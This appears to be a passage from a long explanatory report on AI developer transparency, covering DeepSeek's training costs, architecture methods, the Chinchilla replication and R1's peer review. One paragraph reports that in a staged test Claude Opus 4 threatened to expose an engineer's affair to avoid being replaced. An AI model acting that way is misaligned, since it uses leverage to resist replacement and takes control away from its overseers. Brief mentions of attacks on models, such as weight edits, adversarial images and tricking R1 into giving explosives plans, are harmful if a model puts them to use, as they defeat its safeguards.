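|---|---|---|
| Size, architecture, parent models, running requirements | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| How the company acquired its data | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Amount and make-up of the data | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Computation and energy | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Training stages, aims and code | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Capability tests | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Risks and risk tests | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
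| Safeguards built into the model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Amount and kinds of use | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

An engineer who wanted to build a similar model would learn far more from DeepSeek, but a hospital deciding whether to let staff use one would learn more from Anthropic. Anthropic tested risks before release, named the outside parties it had hired to help, and measured whether its safeguards worked. It has also published an analysis of a million consumer conversations. DeepSeek published a list of risks but earned no point for testing them before release. Only four of the 13 companies earned that point, and three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and AI21 Labs) gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

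The index has no indicator for failed attempts, but both companies reported some. DeepSeek's R1 report describes two approaches the company abandoned. One rewarded the model for each good step of reasoning rather than for the final answer, and the other searched through possible answers as a chess program searches through moves. DeepSeek cautioned that its failure did not prove either approach useless. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 focuses on failures of behaviour. In one staged test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Outsiders could not easily have discovered either fact on their own, and neither helps sell the product, so both are easier to believe than a claim that the model is safe.

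Open reports from 2026, like R1's, tell outsiders a great deal about what the developers did with the data and much less about what was in it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives its total size (250 billion parameters), the number of parameters it uses for each token (15 billion) and the amount of training text (10 trillion tokens, chosen from a pool of 20 trillion). It also gives the share of parameters, about 2.3%, that the developers could carry over from the previous model. Moonshot's report on K3 describes the architecture at length, and the newsletter Latent Space says readers found it unusually rich and unusually dense. Moonshot also released AgentEnv, its software for training agents in a closed-off environment.

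### What researchers do with the weights

Outsiders can use a model's weights to do their own research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried to establish which kinds of research depend on having the weights. They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned any of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract, and kept the 258 that had used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they found 137 papers that used closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3.

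They sorted the work into eight kinds. Prompting, which means giving a model input and studying the output, works with closed models as well as open ones. The papers on closed models did almost nothing else. The other seven kinds mostly or entirely need the weights:

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a task or subject | 67% | Mostly |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | Mostly |
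| Compressing the model | 27% | Yes |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16% | Yes |
| Continuing its pre-training on large amounts of text | 8% | Yes |
| Combining it with other models | 8% | Yes |
| Testing computing hardware with it | 1% | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models, so these are not shares of all research with such models.

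Fine-tuning is marked "mostly" because companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune some closed models through a paid service. The customer uploads examples but sees little of what happens to the model, and cannot try a new training method. No paper in the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 sample involved fine-tuning those models, so Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight that used the service on older models. Open weights allowed researchers at Stanford to invent prefix-tuning in 2021, a method that adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its parameters unchanged. They demonstrated it on GPT-2, and their paper has since been cited more than 4,000 times.

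Safety research depends heavily on being able to examine a model. In one study that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers changed single layers of a model and found that even minor edits could make it give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology. In another, researchers used a model's internal calculations to design images that controlled its answers more than 80% of the time. Outsiders could not have used either method on a closed model, but an attack they discover on an open model may also work on closed ones.

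The study shows that weights make more kinds of research possible, but it does not measure the value of that research. Miller and colleagues used citations only as a rough guide to importance. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few graphics processors. K3 is at least 40 times larger. According to Latent Space, just loading it takes about eight of AMD's most advanced chips, and serving many users may take 64 or more. One enthusiast ran it on a MacBook by fetching only the experts needed for each token, but each token took 16 seconds. At that speed, a 500-word answer would take about three hours, so a test with hundreds of questions would be impractical. Academics who rent K3 from a hosting company may only be able to prompt it, as with a closed model.

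### Methods that other laboratories adopted

Published methods have had a more visible effect on other developers. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 share one basic design, a mixture of many small experts instead of fewer large ones. DeepSeek had argued for small experts in early 2024. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses 8 at a time, which allows about 10¹⁶ combinations. If its experts were four times as large, it could have 96 and use 2 at a time for the same computation, which would allow only 4,560 combinations. More combinations let the experts specialise more narrowly.

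The router, the part of the network that picks the experts, may send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the others untrained and their chips idle. Developers used to discourage this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but the penalty pulls the model away from predicting text. For V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert i an adjustable bias, bᵢ. The system picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, then lowers bᵢ for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the system picks, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes. Other developers adopted this part of the design less uniformly, and according to the survey, the three models balance their experts in different ways.

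A second method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. While a model generates text, each layer uses information from all the earlier tokens. The software stores this information as two sets of numbers per token, called keys and values, to avoid recalculating it. V3 has 128 attention heads, which process the earlier tokens in parallel. With 128 numbers per head for each key and each value, ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's method stores 576, about 57 times fewer: a compressed version of 512 numbers, from which the keys and values are calculated, plus 64 that record the token's position. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes instead of 512 gigabytes. The saving over most rivals was smaller, because many had already made groups of heads share their keys and values.

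DeepSeek published this method with its V2 model in 2024. Moonshot adopted it for K2, whose report describes the architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek's V3. According to Latent Space, Moonshot's K3 still uses a modified version in some layers two years after V2, alongside a newer kind of attention that Moonshot developed.

It is harder to tell which developers learned from others to use specialist models as teachers. For V3, DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and code, then used their answers as training examples for the final model. Moonshot also trained several specialists for K3, but combined them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and training shifts its probabilities towards those a specialist would have given at each token. Training reduces the average of log(p/q), where p is the probability the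 model gave to the token it wrote and q is the specialist's. The model is therefore corrected on its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* also mentions consolidating specialists. Latent Space calls this recipe increasingly standard among leading developers, but several teams could have arrived at it independently.

Adoption by rivals is also some evidence that a method works. A rival that bases a large training run on the method could lose a lot of money if the method fails, so its choice is stronger evidence than a citation. But a rival may copy a successful model's whole design without testing each part, and then the success of the rival's model shows only that the parts work together.

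### Advice to chipmakers

The V3 report also recommended that AI chip makers add separate hardware for moving data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Because a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data from one chip to another, DeepSeek had to assign 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to communication, leaving about 15% fewer for the model's calculations.

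Lee Kai-fu, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek in person to ask its young engineers for technical advice, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Lee did not say when this happened or what they discussed. His account makes it plausible that Nvidia took the report seriously, but it does not show that Nvidia changed a chip because of it. Huang publicly praised R1 as "an excellent innovation" during an earnings call in February 2025.

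### Guessing at closed laboratories' methods

Since closed developers say so little about training, outsiders often assume that they do roughly what the open reports describe. There are some good reasons for this. All the leading laboratories build on the same published research, and employees move between them. Closed laboratories can also read open reports, so they have probably at least tried any published method that is clearly better and suits their hardware.

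OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide a partial test of whether outsiders can infer OpenAI's methods from DeepSeek's reports. Anyone who had guessed from those reports that OpenAI used a mixture of experts would have been right about gpt-oss, whose larger model has about 117 billion parameters and uses around 5 billion for each token. They would have been wrong to guess that it also used multi-head latent attention, because gpt-oss makes groups of heads share keys and values instead. The test provides little evidence about OpenAI's best models, since a company has good reason to leave its most valuable methods out of a model it gives away.

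DeepSeek also designed V3 around the slow connections of the H800. A laboratory with faster connections, or with Google's or Amazon's chips, faces different limits and might sensibly choose a different design. A richer laboratory can use more parameters for each token, pay more people to write training examples and run more experiments before it settles on a design. Commentators have tried to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-5 models from open models and the memory of the available chips, and their estimates range from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

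Methods also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers in late 2024, while Moonshot trained K3 in 2026 to work with 4-bit weights, which suit newer chips. By then, the V3 report would have misled a reader about K3, a leading open model, and was an even less reliable guide to closed ones. Sometimes the closed model comes first, as when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, four months before DeepSeek released R1. R1 showed that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could produce similar reasoning, but not that OpenAI had used the same method.

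Open models also differ from one another in design. The survey of mixture-of-experts models lists several designs on which the field has reached no conclusion, including AI21's Jamba, which alternates ordinary attention layers with another kind called Mamba layers. If different designs can produce good models, outsiders cannot tell from a closed model's performance which design it uses.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly a method's use by several open laboratories suggests that closed ones use it too. Suppose the open laboratories would all use it with probability 0.9 if the closed ones did, and with probability 0.5 if the closed ones did not, perhaps because it suits restricted chips or small budgets. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, which would raise a reader's estimate that the closed laboratories use it from 50% to 64%.

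Readers can be more confident about how much computation a result requires than about how much a particular laboratory used. If DeepSeek reached a certain level of performance with 2,048 restricted chips, a laboratory with better chips could reach it with no more computation by following the same method. The computation DeepSeek reported is therefore an upper limit on the amount needed, provided that the report is accurate.

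## Checking reported training costs by calculation

Outsiders can test some claims in a technical report with arithmetic. Training a model of a known size on a known amount of text takes a roughly predictable number of operations, and a chip can perform only so many per second. A claim of too few GPU-hours must therefore be false. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training V3 passes this test. In January 2025, many investors and journalists mistook it for the whole cost of the model, although DeepSeek had written that it was not.

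### DeepSeek's hours and dollars

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek lists the GPU-hours for three stages of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
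| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported GPU-hours for pre-training agree with other numbers in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens take 2,664,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 2,048 H800 chips would finish that in 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, so no one was billed the $5.576 million. That figure is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rate of $2 per hour, and a reader who thinks $3 is more realistic can raise the total by half.

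People still get the origin of V3's cost figure wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, presents as a success a case in which a model checked the claim that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The model correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high. But it also labelled the dollar figure a community estimate that DeepSeek's paper did not report, when the figure is in a table in that paper's introduction. The human reviewer marked the verdict as right.

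### Operations per token

When a model processes a token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each weight the token uses, which makes 2 FLOP. In training, the chip must then work backwards through the layers, calculating how the error depends on each layer's input and on each weight. Each of these calculations takes another 2 FLOP per weight, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. With N active parameters and D training tokens, V3's pre-training took about

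6ND = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours equal 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

Epoch AI made the same calculation soon after R1's release. It assumed a version of the H800 with a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work, and found that the chips had run at 23% of their peak. A result above 100% would have proved the claim false. DeepSeek's description of the chips, with 132 processing units each and NVSwitch connections, fits a faster version with a peak of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, which lowers the share to 17%. The rule of 6 leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which adds about 14% by V3's published dimensions, so the true share is probably closer to 20%.

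In an early comment on V3, Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so training on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's chips therefore averaged 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, almost the same rate as DeepSeek's. V3 needed an eleventh of the GPU-hours because it uses about an eleventh of the parameters for each token.

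Someone who knew only V3's size and the amount of text could have predicted the cost fairly well. In a separate study of research spending, Epoch AI converts computation into money like this:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Epoch uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second per chip. If the chips achieve between 30% and 50% of that, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 should cost between $3.7 million and $6.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's reported $5.328 million is towards the upper end of that range.

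Epoch found it harder to explain why the run had cost so much, and attributed the cost to communication between chips. In each of V3's 58 mixture-of-experts layers, a token's 7,168 numbers have to reach 8 experts, most of them on other chips. At two bytes per number, that is about 10²⁰ bytes over the whole of pre-training. If everything went over the slower connections between machines, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, this step alone would take 11 days, and training repeats it several times in different forms. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by having chips calculate and send data at the same time, and it limited each token to experts on four machines.

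Some people doubted the figure because V3 seemed too good for so little computation. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train and scored worse. Epoch attributes the difference to V3's better design and possibly better data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as extremely good for the amount of computation used to train it. Anyone can test V3's quality by running the weights, so DeepSeek could hardly have invented that part of the claim.

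Outsiders can also confirm the model's size. The configuration file that comes with the weights gives 58 layers, each with 256 experts made of three tables of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. These multiply to 654 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek reports. The nine experts that each token uses in a layer (eight chosen by the router and one that is always active) account for 23 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. The weights contain no similar record of the hours or tokens used in training, so outsiders must rely on DeepSeek's report for both. The calculation shows that these two numbers are compatible.

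### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a model without one of its components to see what that component contributes.

The report describes some of this excluded work. Before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek tried the method on two models similar in size to its earlier V2-Lite and V2, using about a trillion tokens, and compared the results with 16-bit training. V2 has 21 billion active parameters, so one run of that size takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At the computing rate of V3's training, that is around 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000. DeepSeek also used an early model in the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and the 5,000 GPU-hours it lists for V3's later training are probably too few to include training that model.

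Salaries and the cost of collecting data are missing too. In IBM's accounts for Granite, the final pre-training run made up a fifth of the total. The same proportion would put V3's total at about $27 million, but there is no reason to think that DeepSeek divided its spending as IBM did.

At the end of January 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a very different estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*: about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers and another $944 million to run them. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shares these with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two use them for trading, research, training and serving customers.

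The $1.6 billion server cost is best treated as a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis refers readers to another of its products for the details. OODA Loop's summary of the same article gives about $1.3 billion, perhaps because it used an earlier version.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not contradict DeepSeek's figure. The $1.6 billion is the price of all the equipment, while the $5.576 million is the value of the time used to train V3 on part of it. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million GPU-hours in a year. Training V3 took 2.788 million of them, or 0.6%.

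SemiAnalysis's numbers give some support to DeepSeek's hourly price. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the total is about $2.5 billion, or $51,000 per chip. With constant use, this comes to $1.45 per chip per hour, and V3's training would have cost about $4 million. If the chips were idle half the time, those figures would double to $2.90 and about $8 million. A rental price normally includes a share of the cost of owning the hardware, which Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek's figure leaves out.

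### How people read the number in January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell a month after the V3 report was published. TechSpot put the one-day loss at $600 billion and attributed it to the claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources of the big technology companies. Investors wondered why anyone would keep buying so many expensive chips if a small company could match the leading models for $6 million.

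Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* argued that investors had compared two different kinds of cost. DeepSeek had given the computing cost of its final run, while American executives had spoken loosely of what a model cost to train, perhaps including staff and equipment. Creative Strategies noted that outsiders did not know what Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had counted. It also thought both sides had chosen figures that suited them. American companies raising money from investors benefit from quoting high costs, and a laboratory short of chips has reason to quote only its final run.

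DeepSeek's rivals also disputed the comparison. Amodei wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. If his figure, like DeepSeek's, covered only training runs, DeepSeek's cost was perhaps five or ten times lower, for a model that came out about half a year later. That is a large saving, but developers had been reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance every year, by a factor of four according to an estimate that Patel and colleagues cite.

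The SemiAnalysis estimate then led some journalists to the opposite mistake. TechSpot attributed V3's cost to R1 and contrasted it with "true costs" of $1.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* said the estimate undermined the idea that DeepSeek had reinvented training with dramatically lower investment. The estimate does suggest that DeepSeek owned more than 2,048 chips, but DeepSeek had never written otherwise. Its report says only that V3 was trained on a cluster of that size. Patel and colleagues themselves called the $6 million headline wrong, but acknowledged that the paper attributes the sum to the training run alone.

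Willison's reading in December had been more accurate than most of these. He concluded that it was now possible to train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. The report supports this if "train" means one successful run by people who already know what to do. It is not evidence that a newcomer could build such a model for that amount, or that DeepSeek itself had.

The report was also a poor reason to expect lower demand for chips. If computation becomes more productive, companies may buy less of it or use it to build better models, and investors could not tell from DeepSeek's numbers which would happen. Patel and colleagues said that rental prices for H100s were already rising.

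### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that the true cost was high and would have revealed how many chips the company had. The peer-reviewed *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later reported a cost of only $294,000.

Press accounts said that DeepSeek had trained R1 on 512 H800s for 80 hours. That is 41,000 GPU-hours, which would cost only $82,000 at $2 an hour. The paper's cost table accounts for the other $212,000 of the $294,000 total. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, on the same 512 chips for 198 hours. This took 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000. Creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000. DeepSeek's description of R1's own training as taking "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours" is slightly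 inconsistent, because four full days would be 96 hours and would add $16,000.

The table's $294,000 for R1 leaves out the cost of training the base model. R1 started from V3's base, so the final runs for the whole model come to about $5.9 million. The table also leaves out DeepSeek's trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. A company without a base model as good as V3's could not have produced R1 for $294,000.

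The hours reported for R1-Zero are physically plausible. Training took 10,400 steps, each generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 5.3 million answers. Epoch had estimated an average length of about 4,000 tokens from a graph in the first version of the paper. Even at 10,000 tokens per answer and 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, to cover both generating the answers and learning from them, the total is only 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Over the reported hours, the chips would have averaged about 2% of their peak speed. This is unsurprising because a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

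Before DeepSeek published R1's training cost, Epoch estimated it at about $1 million. Epoch had to guess how many answers the model wrote in each step, which it warned was its biggest uncertainty. It took 1,024 questions with 64 answers each from DeepSeek's earlier work, which gave 128 times the true number of answers. But Epoch also overestimated how efficiently the chips would work. It assumed about the same efficiency as in pre-training and thought even 5% of peak was unrealistically low. The two errors largely cancelled out, leaving an estimate about 3.4 times too high. A reader who judged the assumptions only by how close the final estimate was would have trusted them far too much.

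If the $294,000 figure is right, Patel and colleagues were wrong about why DeepSeek did not report the cost. DeepSeek may not have worked it out, or may not have thought it important. As Dye's model predicts, outsiders could not tell either case from deliberate concealment.

### DeepSeek's serving speed

DeepSeek also published figures for how fast its own servers ran its models, which outsiders could check by building a similar system. The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, did so on 96 H100 chips in 12 machines. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that, with inputs of 2,000 tokens, each machine processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second. LMSYS said this nearly matched DeepSeek's speed and believed its system was the first open-source one to do so.

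The SGLang team split the work as DeepSeek does. One group of chips processed the users' inputs, which requires a lot of calculation, and another generated the answers, which mostly requires fast memory. The team also spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip held only a few and could apply them to many users' tokens at once.

The test makes it unlikely that DeepSeek had greatly exaggerated. It doesn't settle the matter completely, because the SGLang team's H100s had faster connections than DeepSeek's H800s, and a live service receives inputs of very different lengths. SGLang (2025) later claimed in a presentation that more than ten other teams had reproduced its result. The developers of vLLM, another program for running models, reported 2,200 tokens a second per chip, compared with SGLang's 2,800, though they used H200s, which have more memory.

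These measurements also suggest that DeepSeek could have made a healthy margin on V3, at least when its servers were busy. Patel and colleagues had suspected that it was selling access at cost to win customers. At $2 per chip per hour, a machine with eight H100s costs $16 an hour, and at SGLang's speed it generates 80 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost about 20 cents. DeepSeek originally charged $1.10 per million for V3, about five times as much, which agrees with SGLang's own comparison.

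R1-Zero's training looks even easier at these speeds. At 2,800 tokens a second, one chip would need about 5,300 hours to write 5.3 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, a twentieth of the chip time DeepSeek reported. Training is slower than serving because the chips must also update the weights, and many of them may have to wait for the longest answers to finish. But DeepSeek clearly reported enough hours for the work it described.

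### The Chinchilla scaling law

Calculation can also uncover mistakes in the analysis of an experiment. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in proportion. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

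They reached this conclusion by three methods. The third used a formula for the loss L, the average prediction error at the end of training:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The second term falls as the number of parameters N grows, and the third falls as the number of training tokens D grows. Once researchers have estimated the five constants from the training runs, they can find the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed value of 6ND.

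The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chinchilla's computing budget would have trained a model of about 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, instead of one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion.

DeepMind had not published the data, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of it from a graph in DeepMind's paper. Each dot on the graph represented a model. Its position showed the model's size and training computation, and its colour showed the loss. The researchers extracted the dots from the PDF and converted each colour into a loss value, accurate to about 0.01. Excluding five outliers left 240 models for refitting the formula.

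"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" reports constants that differ clearly from DeepMind's. For example, the exponent β was 0.366 instead of 0.285. The new constants give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

DeepMind's margins of error were also suspiciously narrow. For the exponent that describes how fast model size should grow with computation, the paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

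After publishing a first version of their paper, they identified two causes. One was that DeepMind had rounded β to 0.28 in the text, which distorted the formula's predictions. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data term about 13% too large. The more precise value remained in comments in the source files of DeepMind's paper, which anyone could download.

The more serious problem was in the software that searched for the best constants. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, and the resulting change in scale made the program stop before it found the best fit. This also explains the narrow margins of error. DeepMind had estimated them by repeating the search on many random samples of the data, and the answers hardly differed because each search stopped close to where it started. The original authors confirmed the mistake.

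Most developers could carry on as before, because the corrected analysis supported DeepMind's main advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the results under various changes and also found the advice robust. The correction most affected researchers who had used the published constants in their own calculations, for example to decide how to divide spending between training a model and running it.

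This check was more thorough than the one on V3 because DeepMind had published more numbers that had to agree with one another. Hundreds of data points had to fit one formula, and three methods had to lead to the same recommendation. Besiroglu and colleagues still had to assume that the losses in the graph were correct. If DeepMind had measured them wrongly, the new constants would be wrong too.

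### Possible figures and true ones

Because so few numbers are published, a calculation can reveal that a reported training cost is false only if the cost is far too low. DeepSeek would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours to pre-train V3 with its chips running at full 8-bit speed, so any claimed cost above about $0.9 million would have been physically possible. A claim of one million GPU-hours would have implied that the chips ran at 46% of peak speed, which engineers would have found suspicious but not impossible.

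If DeepSeek had really used 5 million GPU-hours, because its chips ran more slowly than it said or because it had to repeat part of the run, the reported 2.788 million would look just as plausible. DeepSeek says that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model during training, and no calculation can test that. A wrong token count would not stand out either. If V3 had trained on 20 trillion tokens in the reported time, its chips would have run at 23% of peak instead of 17%.

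A dishonest company would also do the calculation before publishing and choose a number that passed. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that DeepSeek reported its hours accurately. A true figure would almost certainly pass the check, and a false one might pass with probability 0.7. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the reader's confidence from 75% to 81%. Outsiders have found other evidence that supports DeepSeek's account, such as hardware traces consistent with the chips it named, but these traces don't show how long the chips ran. To confirm the hours, someone would have to see the cluster's own logs.

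## Peer review of DeepSeek-R1 and the dispute over distillation

Outsiders cannot tell from GPU-hours what text went into a model, so they have had to rely on expert judgement and the word of rival companies. *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper on 17 September 2025, after eight referees had examined it. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's models. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and three American government agencies have accused DeepSeek of collecting the outputs of American models on a large scale.

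### What review added to the paper

DeepSeek's January 2025 version was 22 pages long and left out most of the settings another laboratory would need to repeat the training. After the referees' comments, DeepSeek added details about its data, methods and safety tests, and toned down passages that made the model sound human.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, gives the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the clip ratio, which limits how strongly a single answer can change the model. DeepSeek set the clip ratio to 10 and warns that a lower value can hurt performance and a higher one can make training unstable. Anyone who worked from the January version had to find this out by trial and error.

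DeepSeek also added scores for three intermediate models, so readers can see roughly what each stage of training contributed:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1: base model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2: after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3: after fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
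| R1: after a last round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 87.6% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. In AlpacaEval, another model judges answers to ordinary requests. R1-Zero was already almost as good at mathematics as R1, and the other training stages mainly improved the model's performance on other tasks.

R1-Zero's score is higher than in the January version, which reported that it solved 71.0% of the AIME problems. The increase may reflect extra training, since DeepSeek now describes a jump in performance at step 8,200, when it doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. R1's score stayed at 79.8%.

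The January version said very little about safety. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek acknowledges that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. It rates the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and as superior when combined with a separate risk control system. That system is not part of the weights, so the better rating does not apply to someone who runs R1 without it. Review improved the record of the model's risks, but much too late to affect the decision to release R1, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by the time the paper appeared.

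The changes in language were modest. DeepSeek still describes an "aha moment" when R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" more often. It also still writes that it "did the data contamination" in pre-training, presumably meaning that it removed contaminated data.

### What the referees could not see

The referees, like anyone else, could test R1's weights. Without the training data or the company's logs, they presumably had to judge DeepSeek's answers about the training by their plausibility.

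Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's reply about OpenAI's outputs "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That standard is fair but not very demanding, because journals generally trust authors to describe their data honestly, and referees have little chance of catching a deliberate omission.

Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples. He thought DeepSeek probably had not needed them, because other laboratories had obtained good results with the same method. Tunstall has some stake in the question, since he works at Hugging Face, which hosts R1 and benefits from the popularity of open models, but others can repeat the experiments his argument rests on.

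A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* was more critical of the review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* says that the 83 pages of supplementary material list how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it or whether it raises copyright problems. This criticism is justified, and the transparency index faulted DeepSeek for much the same omissions. The critic also objects that the safety tests are static, whereas real attackers keep trying new approaches. DeepSeek did test R1 against attempts to get round its safeguards, but a fixed set of attacks cannot show how the model would withstand a persistent attacker.

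Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also refereed the paper, praises DeepSeek because it "showed its hand" but doubts its claims about reasoning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he points out that training rewarded R1-Zero only for correct final answers. If an answer is correct, training reinforces every token in it, including any detours and dead ends. He thinks it strange to conclude that such a model has learned a process of reasoning. He also warns that contamination could account for high scores. DeepSeek's revised paper includes results on fresh test problems, which reduce the concern about contamination but do not resolve his doubt about the reasoning process.

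Kambhampati also explained why the method needs a good base model. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek's algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the group. If all 16 were wrong, the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from the question. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

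1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

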